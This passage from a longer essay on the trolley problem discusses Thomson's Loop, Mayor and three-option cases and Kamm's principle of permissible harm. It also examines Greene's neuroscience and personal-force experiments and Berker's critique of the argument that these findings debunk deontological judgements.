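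In Thomson's next case, Loop, the side track circles back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if nothing on the side track stopped it. The workman there is heavy enough to stop it. The five are thin, but if the trolley goes straight on, their bodies together will stop it before it reaches him. Turning the trolley now saves the five only because it hits the workman, but Thomson still thinks the bystander may turn it.

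| Case | Could the agent save the five if the one vanished? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | No | Wrong |
| Bystander | Yes | Permissible |
| Loop | No | Permissible |
| Hospital gas | Yes | Wrong |

The test therefore conflicts with her judgements in two ways. In Loop, the bystander may act despite counting as using the workman under the test. The doctors in Foot's hospital gas case may not act, although they do not need the patient whom the fumes would kill.

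Thomson defends her verdict on Loop by saying that an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference, but the track matters because it changes what saves the five. With it, they survive only because the trolley hits the workman, whose presence would otherwise contribute nothing to the rescue. Thomson also concedes that some people feel more uncomfortable about turning the trolley in Loop. People's answers depend partly on which other cases they have just read.

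A better reason for treating Loop like Bystander is that the workman in Loop is safe only because the trolley would kill the five first. If they vanished, it would run straight on, round the loop and into him. The young man at the surgeon's clinic, by contrast, is safe whatever happens to the patients. Thomson notices that the five shield the workman just as he would shield them if the trolley were turned. She asks whether a bystander who does nothing uses the five to save the one, and answers that someone who does nothing uses nobody.

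Loop is also a problem for the doctrine of double effect, and Alexander Pruss presents it as part of Thomson's argument against that doctrine. The bystander in Loop needs the trolley to hit the workman, so the workman's death looks like a means of saving the five rather than a side effect. A defender can say that the bystander intends only the collision, but that brings back the problem of closeness. Liezl van Zyl, whose view Lillehammer summarises, focuses on the agent's character. She argues that someone who turns the trolley need not see the workman as an object or a means, even though his death is causally necessary to the rescue.

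### The workman's right to life

Thomson doubts the simple alternative that the surgeon violates the young man's right to life and the bystander violates nobody's rights, because the bystander may infringe the workman's right to life. If the main track were empty and the bystander turned the trolley onto the workman for no reason, he would surely infringe that right. If the workman loses the right because five people need saving, it is unclear why the young man does not lose his for the same reason. It would be circular to say that the workman lacks the right because the bystander may turn the trolley, since the lack of a right was supposed to explain why the bystander may turn it.

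Thomson objects to the suggestion that turning the trolley is permissible because track workmen accept the risk of being hit when they take the job. She argues that nobody asks them to agree to die for people on another track, and that turning the trolley would be just as permissible if the six people on the tracks were young children or people someone had pushed out of helicopters.

Thomson concludes that the bystander probably wrongs the workman, though he is permitted to do so. The bystander sacrifices a life that the workman did not volunteer. She thinks this explains why many people feel uneasy about turning the trolley and deny that anyone is required to do it. An aggregative consequentialist can regret the death but cannot agree that turning the trolley is optional, because doing nothing leaves four fewer people alive.

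### Redirecting a threat

If both agents infringe a right to life, something else must justify the bystander. Thomson suggests that he may proceed because his act meets two conditions:

- He saves the five by making the very thing that threatens them threaten one person instead.
- The means he uses to do this do not themselves infringe a stringent right of that person, meaning a right that is especially hard to override.

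She calls this permission a "distributive exemption". It lets people arrange for something that will do harm anyway to harm fewer people. The surgeon cannot appeal to it, because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not make it threaten the young man.

Two further hospital cases show how narrow the exemption is. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five convalescent patients. We can hold it up by pumping a support mechanism, but this will release lethal fumes into another patient's room. Thomson says we may not pump, because the ceiling threatens the five and a different threat, the fumes, would kill the one. In the other, a heating system next door is already sending lethal fumes towards a room of five, and she thinks we may deflect them into a room of one. In both cases, the act that saves the five also gasses a sixth person, whose death does nothing to help them. An aggregative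 consequentialist has to act in both.

It is hard to see why the origin of the fumes should matter so much to the person who breathes them. Thomson answers that the bystander reduces the number of deaths caused by something that will kill people whatever he does, and not merely the number of deaths. She admits that it is not clear to her why only this should be exempt, but she accepts the exemption because it seems plausible and fits her judgements about the cases. Her answer therefore describes those judgements better than it explains them.

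The exemption also helps with threats made by other people. If a villain threatens to bring a ceiling down on five people unless we send fumes into one person's room, we may not obey, because the fumes would not redirect anything that threatens the five. But if he has already started a trolley towards the five, we may turn it towards one person, just as we could if its brakes had failed by accident. Foot's duties also rule out giving in to such threats, but they would forbid the bystander to turn the villain's trolley.

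### Promises and minor rights

Thomson included the condition about means chiefly to rule out toppling a man from a footbridge. The condition needs the word "stringent" because of two minor variants. In one, the bystander has to cross the workman's land without permission to reach the switch. In the other, he can throw the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the workman. Thomson is not sure that he may throw the switch in these cases, but she accepts others' view that he may, since these property rights are trivial.

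The right at stake is much more serious in Thomson's case of the Mayor. The side track has been out of use for ten years. The Mayor has put picnic tables on it and invited patients from the City Hospital to eat there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever turn onto it. One convalescent is having lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen, and the Mayor happens to be standing by the switch. Thomson thinks he plainly may not turn the trolley, since the convalescent is there only because he relied on an official promise. The Mayor would not be using the convalescent, who contributes nothing to the rescue.

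For an aggregative consequentialist, the promise matters only through its effects. If breaking it would make people distrust the city's safety notices, and more than four people would die as a result, the Mayor should leave the switch alone. Otherwise he should turn the trolley onto the picnic.

To Thomson's surprise, some people think that the Mayor may turn the trolley. She concludes that they consider the convalescent's right less stringent than she does. This makes her proposal hard to test, since she can treat almost any disagreement about a case as a disagreement about how stringent a right is. She replies that these concepts are not precise, and that it is enough if they are hard to apply in the same cases where we are unsure what to do.

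Thomson's 1976 account used a different condition. Mahon explains that it permitted the agent to deflect the trolley only if the one person had no greater claim against the trolley than each of the five. The convalescent had a greater claim than workmen who had been warned of the danger and paid extra for it. A schoolboy who had climbed the fence and ignored the warning signs had a weaker claim, so the account required the agent to turn the trolley onto him.

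Mahon objects to Thomson's later account. If the bystander infringes the workman's right not to be killed, Mahon argues, it cannot matter much to the workman that the bystander has respected his right not to be pushed. This is a fair objection to Thomson's reason for thinking that how someone kills matters, although it could still matter for another reason.

*Case Study 2* (2007), a class handout on the trolley problem, reproduces Kamm's counterexample to the condition about threats. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. Pushing the turntable swings them out of the way but rams it into a bystander, who dies. Thomson's proposal forbids the push because the turntable, not the trolley that threatens the five, kills the bystander. Anyone who thinks the push permissible needs a broader exemption, and Kamm tries to supply one with her own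 theory. It is difficult to make the exemption broad enough to allow pushing the turntable without also allowing us to hold up the ceiling.

### The three-option case

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Alex Friedman, one of her graduate students, had examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including hers, and argued that none worked. According to Mahon, Friedman concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley, and Thomson came to agree. If that is right, Bystander is no objection to Foot, and nobody has to find a difference between the bystander and the surgeon.

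Her main argument gives the bystander a third option. He can let the trolley kill the five, turn it to the right onto the workman, or turn it to the left, where he himself is standing. The argument has four steps:

1. He may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
2. He does not have to turn it onto himself, because morality does not demand such a sacrifice.
3. He may therefore let the five die.
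4. If the track on the left did not exist, it would still be wrong to turn the trolley onto the workman.

Thomson supports the first step by arguing that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can bear the burden himself, must not impose it on another person. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, from Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes her comparison with a man who wants to give money to Oxfam but does not feel like using his own, so he steals someone else's. The bystander's conduct would be worse, because the other person would lose his life. She also thinks it would be a serious moral defect to be willing to die merely on learning that five others would live.

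Suppose everyone involved would have the same amount of future well-being, L, if they survived.

| What the bystander does | Who dies | Total well-being | Aggregative consequentialism | Thomson in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The five | 2L | Wrong | Permissible |
| Turns the trolley onto the workman | The workman | 6L | Permissible | Wrong |
| Turns the trolley onto himself | The bystander | 6L | Permissible | Permissible |

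On the consequentialist view, the bystander may choose between his own death and the workman's, but must not let the five die. If the workman had slightly more to lose, the bystander would have to kill himself.

Step 4 returns to the original case. Thomson considers two kinds of bystander. The first would not have turned the trolley onto himself if he could, so she says he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to sacrifice the workman instead. The second would gladly have died for the five, but the workman may not be so generous, has no duty to be, and has not agreed to die.

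### Whether the bystander must be willing to pay

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that a man who cannot decently regard himself as entitled to do something may still be permitted to do it. Suppose he could save five lives by blackening one toenail, but would refuse to blacken his own. His refusal would be contemptible, but if he could save them by blackening someone else's, he ought to do so. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft in his youth might be a poor person to introduce conscription, but whether he should depends on the reasons for and against it. Shaver concludes that Thomson has found a flaw in the bystander's character, not in the act. He adds that a reluctant bystander could hand the decision to someone who would have been willing to die, and Thomson's point about willingness would not rule out that person turning the trolley.

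Kamm makes a similar point with a spare life preserver. If a man selfishly refuses to throw his own to five drowning people, that does not make it wrong for him to throw them someone else's.

Thomson could answer that a blackened toenail or a lost life preserver is a sacrifice each person has a duty to make, while dying on the track is not. Shaver considers a principle based on this difference, on which I may impose a sacrifice on someone else if I would have had a duty to make it myself, but not if making it would have gone beyond my duty. This version is better because it does not depend on what the bystander is willing to do. But Shaver is more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than that this principle is true.

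Kamm gives several examples in which we may impose on others a burden that nobody has to volunteer for. A government may draft people who had no duty to enlist. I may give evidence that convicts someone, although I would not have to testify against myself. If I have one life preserver to spare, I may throw it to five drowning people instead of to a sixth, even though I could have kept it if I had needed it to stay afloat. In the example closest to Bystander, I may put a shield around the five that will deflect the trolley towards another person, even if I would not have put it there if the trolley would have bounced towards me.

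A defender of Thomson's 2008 view can reply that withholding a life preserver only lets the sixth person die, and that putting up the shield is just as wrong as turning the trolley. Kamm accepts that killing someone differs from failing to aid him, but points out that Thomson's principle about costs does not mention the difference. As stated, the principle would forbid throwing the life preserver to the five. If we restrict it to killing, the distinction between killing and letting die would mostly explain why turning the trolley is wrong, and the bystander's unwillingness to sacrifice himself would add little.

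### From three options to two

Even if the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself, he might still be permitted to do so when he has no such choice. Kamm gives the example of someone who can stop a murder either by killing the murderer or by shooting him in the leg. This person must not kill the murderer, but might be allowed to if there were no other way to prevent the murder. Thomson could say that the cases differ, because this person should shoot the murderer in the leg, whereas the bystander may decline to turn the trolley onto himself. Kamm answers that an option can affect what is permissible even if nobody takes it. A choice between harming oneself and harming another person may create a duty to treat the two people alike, and without the choice there would be no such duty.

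Thomson cannot rely here on the principle of contraction consistency, which supported the argument for saving the larger island. It applies only to options that we *must* choose, and she thinks the bystander in the three-option case may either do nothing or sacrifice himself.

Kamm and Shaver also doubt that turning the trolley onto the workman is wrong in the three-option case. Shaver ranks self-sacrifice as best, turning the trolley onto the workman as next best and doing nothing as worst. On this ranking, a bystander who is too frightened to die for the five falls short of the ideal, but he does worse still if he lets them die. He could make the choice fairer by tossing a coin to decide whether he or the workman dies. Thomson rejects this because it would impose a 50 per cent risk of death on the workman for a rescue that the bystander has no duty to carry out.

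The remaining argument is that the workman has not agreed to die. Shaver observes that if the workman's lack of consent is enough to make turning the trolley wrong, Thomson does not need the three-option case. The argument is also not new, since people who thought the bystander could turn the trolley already knew that the workman had not consented. Kamm agrees that the workman has no duty to accept his death, and thinks he may even send the trolley back if he can. In her view, an act can be permissible even when its victim is permitted to resist it.

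Shaver reports further objections that William FitzPatrick raised in 2009. FitzPatrick argued that examples like the stolen donation do not show that it is wrong to impose a loss on someone as a side effect of diverting a threat, and that respecting the workman as an equal need not forbid turning the trolley. Shaver thinks Thomson could reply that she relies directly on our judgement about the three-option case, not on comparisons with theft or a general theory of respect. Shaver and Kamm do not share that judgement, so the reply would not persuade them.

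### Going back to Foot

Thomson still thought in 2008 that the driver must turn the trolley, because otherwise he would unjustly kill five people. But a bystander who does nothing is not unjust to anyone. Mahon explains this with Thomson's example of a boy who eats a whole box of chocolates while his little brother watches. If the box belongs to both of them, the boy is unjust. If it belongs to him alone, he is greedy and callous, but his brother had no right to a share. Similarly, the five have no right to the bystander's help, even if the side track is empty and he is just too lazy to throw the switch. Mahon concludes that Foot was right from the start. He does not think it matters that turning the trolley would save more lives, because turning it infringes a right and doing nothing does not.

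But if turning the trolley is wrong, the reason cannot be that doing nothing involves no injustice. Kamm imagines a bystander who has promised to save the five. Leaving them to die would then be unjust, but Thomson would presumably still forbid him to turn the trolley, because killing the workman would be a greater injustice than breaking the promise.

Kamm also argues that Foot's account allows the driver too much. Suppose the driver can avoid running over five people only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, or by setting off a bomb whose fragments will kill someone nearby. Either way, he would kill one person instead of five, but Kamm thinks both acts are impermissible. If she is right, we need to know which ways of killing are permissible even for the driver, and the answer may apply to bystanders too.

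In another of her cases, the driver is thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch. If the trolley hits the five, he will have killed them, because he set it in motion, but now he can only save them or let them die. Kamm thinks he may throw the switch. Foot's account would apparently forbid this, although it would have allowed him to turn the trolley a few seconds earlier, when he was on board.

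It would be surprising if falling off the trolley changed what the driver may do, and this is a good reason to doubt that the distinction between killing and letting die settles whether a bystander may turn the trolley. Kamm finds one case in which being the killer seems to matter. A driver who must run over either Jim or Joe may toss a coin, but if a trolley is already heading for Joe, a bystander should not toss a coin to decide whether to kill Jim instead. When more lives are at stake on one side, though, she thinks the need to save them can justify anyone in turning the trolley. She compares this to taking a stranger's car without permission to get someone to hospital. The person's need justifies taking the car, whether or not the taker had a duty to help.

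### A better argument for the reversal

Kamm thinks there is a stronger argument for Thomson's conclusion than the one Thomson gave. A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path the bystander needs to reach five others whom nobody else can rescue. The trolley itself does not threaten the five. Turning left leaves 13 of the 14 people alive, turning right leaves nine, and doing nothing leaves six.

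An aggregative consequentialist will turn left, killing one person to save five. Kamm thinks the bystander should turn right and let the five die. The difference is again four lives, so it is hard to see how the ordinary bystander could be permitted to turn left.

She answers that the five people on an ordinary track have a complaint about being hit by the trolley, while the five at the end of the path have none if the bystander stops providing help he was free not to give. To support this, she imagines a trolley heading only for the path. She thinks the bystander may not turn it onto one person to keep the path clear.

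These judgements are plausible, but the idea of a complaint does not fully explain them. Kamm wants it to cover cases where the wind blows the trolley towards the five, so that nobody is treating them badly. She says they may still have a complaint because they are not receiving "rightful treatment". In that sense, the surgeon's patients seem to have a complaint against their diseases too. Even if turning the trolley is justified only when the five have a complaint, a complaint cannot be enough, because the surgeon would then be justified in operating.

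### Consequences for consequentialism

Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, also argues that Thomson was wrong to change her mind, and says that the problem is still a difficulty for non-consequentialist theories. Aggregative consequentialists can explain why the bystander may turn the trolley by pointing to the four additional survivors. Critics of consequentialism who agree that he may turn it have to accept that people may sometimes kill an innocent person to save others, and then explain why the surgeon may not do so.

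FitzPatrick's *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023) proposes to solve the problem with minor revisions to Foot's theory. According to Lillehammer, FitzPatrick appeals to reasonable norms for sharing the risk that innocent people will die in public spaces. This gives Thomson's exemption a purpose that Thomson herself did not give it. But a survival lottery would also spread the risk of death and save lives, so improving everyone's chances cannot be enough to make a norm reasonable. FitzPatrick has to show why people in a public place share the danger from a runaway trolley but not the danger from one another's failing kidneys.

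Aggregative consequentialism *requires* the bystander to turn the trolley, so it could be wrong about Bystander even if turning is permissible. Helen Frowe also thinks turning is required, but her view doesn't commit her to adding up well-being. She argues that people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Lillehammer reports that Graham finds this premise implausible and argues that the bystander may leave the switch alone. If Graham is right, aggregative consequentialism gives the wrong verdict on a bystander who refuses to turn the trolley.

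Bleeding Heart Libertarians describes an argument by Bradley Gabbard that also uses the common judgement, this time to defend compulsory aid. Gabbard says that about 90 per cent of people think the bystander may turn the trolley. If he may take a man's life to save five, Gabbard argues, surely we may take people's money to save others from dying of poverty. Thomson's 1985 proposal blocks this inference, because taxing someone does not redirect poverty towards him. Gabbard would do better to start from her nail file example, which suggests that saving lives can justify infringing minor property rights.

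If Thomson was right in 2008, Bystander no longer supports minimising deaths even when this means killing someone. It becomes a counterexample to aggregative consequentialism, like the surgeon case. Critics no longer need an exemption for redirected threats, although Kamm's button and bomb show that they would still have to restrict what the driver may do. They would also have to explain why negative duties outweigh positive ones. Thomson knew of no convincing explanation and, as Mahon reports, called the need for one "among the most pressing in all of moral theory".

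Consequentialists can still use Thomson's reversal. She recognised that she had to explain why so many people find it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley. If nine people in ten can be wrong about that, a consequentialist may ask why we should trust the equally widespread judgement that the surgeon must not operate. Thomson could reply that she has an argument against the first judgement and none against the second. But her argument is weak, and consequentialists think they have a good one against the second judgement.

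## The man on the footbridge

Thomson's Footbridge case combines the trolley from Bystander with a victim much like the surgeon's. You are standing on a bridge over the track, between a runaway trolley and five workmen. The only sure way to stop the trolley is to drop something very heavy in front of it. A very heavy man is leaning over the railing beside you to watch. One small shove would send him onto the track, where the trolley would kill him and stop. Everyone Thomson told about the case said that you may not shove him.

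The totals are the same as in Bystander, so an aggregative consequentialist has to push the man. Critics who think the bystander may turn the trolley have to explain why you may not push him.

### The shove and the handrail

Pushing the man meets the first of Thomson's two conditions for redirecting a threat. The trolley already threatens the five, and the push makes it threaten him instead, so she cannot object that the push creates a new threat. The act fails her second condition because shoving a man and toppling him off a bridge infringe his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson does not try to prove this claim, which she thinks a theory of rights should start from and explain. Turning a trolley onto a side track, by contrast, infringes nobody's rights in itself. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

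She then considers a version in which you make the man fall without touching him, by wobbling the low handrail. This seems just as bad as shoving him, but wobbling a handrail doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights either. If he kept his balance, you would have done him no wrong. So the second condition seems to permit the wobble.

Thomson answers by using "means" in a strict sense. Your means of getting the trolley to threaten the man instead of the five include wobbling the handrail and everything else you must accomplish by wobbling it to get that result. The trolley will threaten him only if he falls into its path, so toppling him is one of your means, and it infringes a stringent right. The bystander only has to get the trolley onto the other track, which does not itself infringe such a right.

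This definition covers only what it takes to make the trolley *threaten* the one person and leaves out what it takes to save the five. In Loop, the bystander saves the five only if the trolley hits the workman, and running a trolley into someone surely infringes a stringent right. If Thomson had counted everything it takes to save the five, she would have had to forbid turning the trolley in Loop. Her wording avoids this, but she does not explain why only the means of creating the threat should count, and the main attraction of this restriction is that it gives the verdicts she wants.

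### When the driver would have to topple him

Foot could explain Footbridge more simply, since pushing kills one person and holding back only lets five die. Kamm shows that this explanation is incomplete with the case of a driver who can avoid running over five people only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge. She uses a button because she disagrees with some people's view that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong.

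Kamm also gives a driver three options. He can run over five people, turn the trolley onto a track across a bridge, where it will knock two people off, or press a switch that drops one man in front of it. Someone who only compares how many people the driver would kill should choose the last option, as should an aggregative consequentialist. Kamm thinks it could be permissible to kill the two but not the one, because the two would die as a result of removing the threat to the five, while the one would be used to stop the trolley.

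### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

By 2008, Thomson had come to think that the bystander may not turn the trolley either. She suggested that people accept turning it because it seems a less drastic assault than pushing someone. Kamm doubts this. Suppose you could knock the trolley off course by sending a second trolley into it, but the second one would run over a bystander on the way. Kamm doubts that people would approve, even though you would again be "merely turning a trolley". They would not approve of toppling the heavy man by running a trolley across the bridge either.

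Her own proposal depends on how the harm is related to the good. When the trolley turns away from the five, nothing more has to happen for them to be safe from it. In the circumstances, their safety consists in the trolley's having moved away, and is not a further effect of it, as recovery is an effect of medicine. The second trolley only causes their safety, because it has to push the first one aside before anyone is safe.

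Kamm's principle permits an act if the lesser harm results from the greater good itself, from part of that good, or from a means whose relation to the good is non-causal. It forbids an act if something that merely causes the good directly harms someone, or if it brings about a harm that then serves as a means to the good, as when someone topples a man to stop a trolley.

| Case | How the one person dies | Kamm's verdict |
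|---|---|---|
| Toppling | He falls in front of the trolley and his body stops it | Wrong |
| Two trolleys | The second trolley runs him over on its way to the first | Wrong |
| Turntable and rocks | The five swing to safety, and their weight sets off a rockfall | Permissible |
| Poisonous gas | The gas that doctors need to save the five kills him | Wrong |
| Harmless gas | The gas shifts air currents, which carry deadly germs to him | Permissible |
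| Loop | The turned trolley hits him, which stops it from returning to the five | Permissible |
| Tractor | The turned trolley hits him, and his body stops a tractor that also threatens the five | Apparently wrong |

Loop and Tractor differ in what the collision must achieve. In Loop, turning the trolley removes the only danger the five originally faced, and the collision prevents a new danger that the turn creates. In Tractor, the five are still in mortal danger after the trolley has turned, so hitting the man must produce their safety, not just preserve it. Even in Loop, the principle forbids giving the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hits him.

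Kamm acknowledges that the principle fails in a second tractor case. The trolley kills someone on the side track as before, but this time it also presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible, although it does not by itself make the five safe. She concludes that what matters may be that removing a threat kills the person, rather than that removing it amounts to the greater good.

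Kamm also suggests why any of this should matter. On her account, one person in the permissible cases takes the place of others who would have suffered harm, while in the impermissible ones the agent *subordinates* him to them. This describes the heavy man well, since the rescuer uses his body to stop the trolley. It is less convincing for the two gas cases. In both, the doctors release a gas knowing that it will lead to a patient's death, and he contributes nothing to the rescue. If releasing a gas that poisons him puts its usefulness ahead of his life, so does releasing one that sends germs to him. An aggregative consequentialist has to release the gas in both cases. Many critics of consequentialism would refuse in both, and Kamm's principle gives them little reason to change their minds.

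### What happens in the brain

In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene (not the Green who defended Harris's lottery) and his colleagues began to study what produces these verdicts, rather than trying to justify them. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) describes the experiments in detail. Nine people lay in a scanner that tracked oxygenated blood, a sign of brain activity, while they judged 14 "personal" moral dilemmas, 19 "impersonal" ones and 20 questions with no moral content. The researchers ran a similar experiment with nine other people and later added 32 more people. They counted a dilemma as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat. Footbridge is therefore personal, and Foot's tram driver case is impersonal.

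Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. Greene proposed a *dual-process* theory. According to this theory, people weigh harms and benefits when they consider turning the trolley, and they approve of it, but the thought of pushing the man triggers an emotional response that overrides this weighing.

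If this is right, people who approve of pushing should take longer to answer, because they have to overcome the alarm. In the first study, approving answers to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and disapproving ones 5.0 seconds. But in one of the dilemmas, a young architect wonders whether to push his hated boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly says no, which lowers the average time for disapproval without showing anything about Footbridge. When researchers removed such cases, they found no reliable difference.

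Greene's *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he describes as work in progress, defends the original statistical test as standard but agrees that the response times did not support his theory. Greene relies instead on other evidence. In a 2008 experiment, a distracting task slowed consequentialist answers to difficult personal dilemmas but not deontological ones. Patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approve of personal harm more often than other people do. In another study, people who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of pushing the man than people who had watched a dull documentary.

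Berker points out that the distracting task did not make consequentialist answers less common, although the theory seems to predict that it would. Greene denies that this counts against the theory. Activity in one brain area associated with emotion also accompanied consequentialist answers. The dilemmas themselves are a more basic problem, because when Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify them, a majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only five of 19 personal dilemmas. The scans are therefore weaker evidence about the two moral theories than the labels suggest, though they support the idea that different kinds of harm engage different processes.

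### Hands, poles and trap doors

*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested Footbridge more directly. People in public places in New York and Boston each judged one of four versions. In every version, a bystander called Joe could stop the trolley using a workman wearing a heavy backpack. Joe was too light to stop it himself, and there was no time to take off the backpack. Greene's 2010 notes give the proportions who approved.

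| How Joe makes the workman fall | Number asked | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch beside him | 160 | 59% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch some way off | 82 | 63% |

The use of what the researchers call *personal force* mattered, but touching the workman or standing near him made no significant difference. An agent applies personal force when the force that directly strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing with a pole counts, but opening a trap door does not, because gravity makes the victim fall.

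The researchers asked everyone how likely the plan was to work in real life, because people might have disapproved of pushing if they doubted it would stop a real trolley. Those who expected a worse result did approve less, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers controlled for this. They found the same pattern when 91 other people judged a man who removes a passenger from an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people rated pushing the passenger out by hand at 2.28, pushing him out with an oar at 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back at 3.3.

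These results are awkward for Thomson and Kamm. Opening a trap door under someone topples him just as wobbling a handrail does, and Thomson's strict sense of "means" rules out both. Kamm thinks her driver's button is as bad as a push. Yet about three in five of the people who judged the trap door approved of using it. Both philosophers could still be right, but they cannot claim to be explaining a judgement that nearly everyone shares.

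Another experiment, with 366 people, varied force and intention separately. It used Loop, in which the man's body stops the trolley, and a version in which a heavy weight behind him stops it, so that his death is a side effect. In two further cases, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and another man is in the way. Joe either collides with him while running or deliberately pushes him aside. Only the deliberate push scored significantly lower than the others. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study of 19 dilemmas, they found a similar interaction. These are the average scores, with 4 meaning "permissible":

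| | Death as a means | Death as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Killing as a means lowered the score by 0.67 without personal force and by 1.61 with it. Force made no significant difference when the death was a side effect. The evidence is mixed on whether people object to killing as a means when nobody uses personal force, since the reanalysis found a smaller effect and the Loop experiment found none. Greene and colleagues think these results challenge philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect because it matches common intuitions, and they ask whether those philosophers will also accept a "doctrine of personal force".

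### The debunking argument

Peter Singer and Greene both argue that these findings weaken the case against consequentialism. Berker states their main argument as follows:

1. The emotional process behind deontological judgements responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. The process therefore responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. Deontological judgements, unlike consequentialist ones, therefore carry no weight.

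Singer supports the second premise with a story about evolution. For most of human history, people could attack one another only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or using a stone, so we developed a strong aversion to that kind of violence. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that existed a million years ago or by one invented recently. Greene accepts Berker's version as broadly fair, but would conclude only that the findings cast doubt on deontological judgements without casting the same doubt on consequentialist ones.

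Berker first dismisses some simpler arguments. A judgement's origin in emotion does not show that it is wrong, because emotions may help people notice what matters. Calling an emotional reaction an unreliable shortcut to the moral truth begs the question unless that truth has already been established. An appeal to evolution alone favours neither side, because our ability to compare numbers of deaths has an evolutionary history too.

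He then raises four objections to the main argument, one of which is that the first premise may be false. Pushing Kamm's turntable into a bystander is personal under Greene's original definition, but Kamm judges it permissible. Personal force may not be the right replacement for that definition, because forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint, or tricking him into stepping backwards, might seem just as bad as pushing him. Greene denies that such cases would refute his findings, since he does not claim that only personal force affects people's judgements.

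Berker also suspects that the second premise will look less plausible once we know what people are responding to. Whether someone has created a new danger may matter morally even if physical closeness does not. Greene replies that the pole and trap door versions differ in personal force and in nothing else that could matter morally.

The third objection is that deontologists can make a matching complaint, that consequentialist judgements are unreliable because they *ignore* something relevant, such as the separateness of persons. Greene answers that consequentialists deliberately judge trolley cases by the number of deaths, so whether Joe uses a pole or a trap door does not influence them. This shows that one irrelevant feature does not distort their judgements, but not that the number of deaths is the only feature that matters, which deontologists deny.

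Finally, Berker argues that neuroscience contributes nothing to Greene's argument, because the conclusion rests entirely on the moral claim that it does not matter whether harm is personal. Greene agrees that his argument needs such a claim, but compares it to an argument about juries. If researchers show that a defendant's race affects death penalty verdicts, we can conclude that some verdicts are unfair. That conclusion also depends on the moral premise that race should not matter, but the research is still essential. Greene adds that brain scans are just one source of support for the psychological theory he relies on.

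Greene is right about the juries. Evidence about what influences a judgement can give people a reason to doubt it, and few would say it matters morally whether the workman is pushed with a pole or dropped through a trap door. But this supports much less than Singer needs. In the 2009 experiment, 69 per cent of people rejected pushing the workman by hand, and 37 per cent still rejected dropping him by remote control. Even if the whole difference is a mistake, personal force accounts for only 32 of those 69 percentage points.

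The experiment also doesn't show which of two inconsistent judgements to change. If force is irrelevant, people who approve of the trap door but condemn the push should perhaps approve of both, or perhaps condemn both. A switch may just make it easier to forget that one is killing somebody. People find it easier to kill at a distance, but it would be strange to take this as evidence that distant killings are better justified. In explaining why people accept turning the trolley, Thomson (2008) uses a similar observation about drastic assaults to cast doubt on the *consequentialist* verdict.

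Greene (2014) makes another argument in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*. He compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. In unfamiliar situations, he thinks we should rely more on conscious reasoning, which he compares to manual mode and believes favours certain forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the idea of unfamiliarity on which this argument depends. That idea is hard to apply to Footbridge. On Singer's account, pushing a man to his death is exactly the kind of act our reactions evolved for, but doing it to save five people is very unusual.

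Königs (2018) notes that Greene has changed his argument several times since Berker's attack and has tried hard to show that his empirical work matters. In the later version, Greene does not claim that one feature of Footbridge explains every deontological judgement. But reasoning also needs premises, and someone who reasons carefully from a constraint against killing will not become a consequentialist just by suppressing an emotional response.

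### Whether the argument reaches the lottery

Someone who votes for Harris's survival lottery pushes nobody, and a computer selects the donor. If people object to the scheme, the personal force of those who decide on it cannot be the reason. The same is true of Foot's judge, who only has to pass a sentence.

A debunker could point out that a surgeon must cut the donor open, which involves personal force. People may imagine the operation when they judge the scheme. We could test this by describing a machine that painlessly removes the organs while the donor sleeps. If most objections then disappeared, Greene's explanation would apply to the lottery after all. But Maclean's objection that killing A treats him only as the owner of useful organs would be just as strong against the machine, and so would the complaint that nobody asked him whether he wanted to take part.

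To dismiss these objections, Greene would need to debunk the distinction between harming people as a means and harming them as a side effect. In his 2010 notes, he says he will argue in a forthcoming book that this distinction is also a by-product of how our emotional reactions represent actions. That would be a broader claim and harder to defend. Nearly everyone agrees that it does not matter whether Joe uses a pole, but many people believe, on reflection, that it matters whether somebody uses another person's body. The hospital gas case would also remain, since the patient there dies as a side effect and nobody pushes him.

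### Six people in suitcases

Another defense of the push does not require explaining away anyone's reaction. The philosophy blog Fake Noûs describes a larger version of the suitcase case, with one person on the bridge and five on the track. As with the surgeon's machine, pushing the suitcase on the bridge would reduce each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six.

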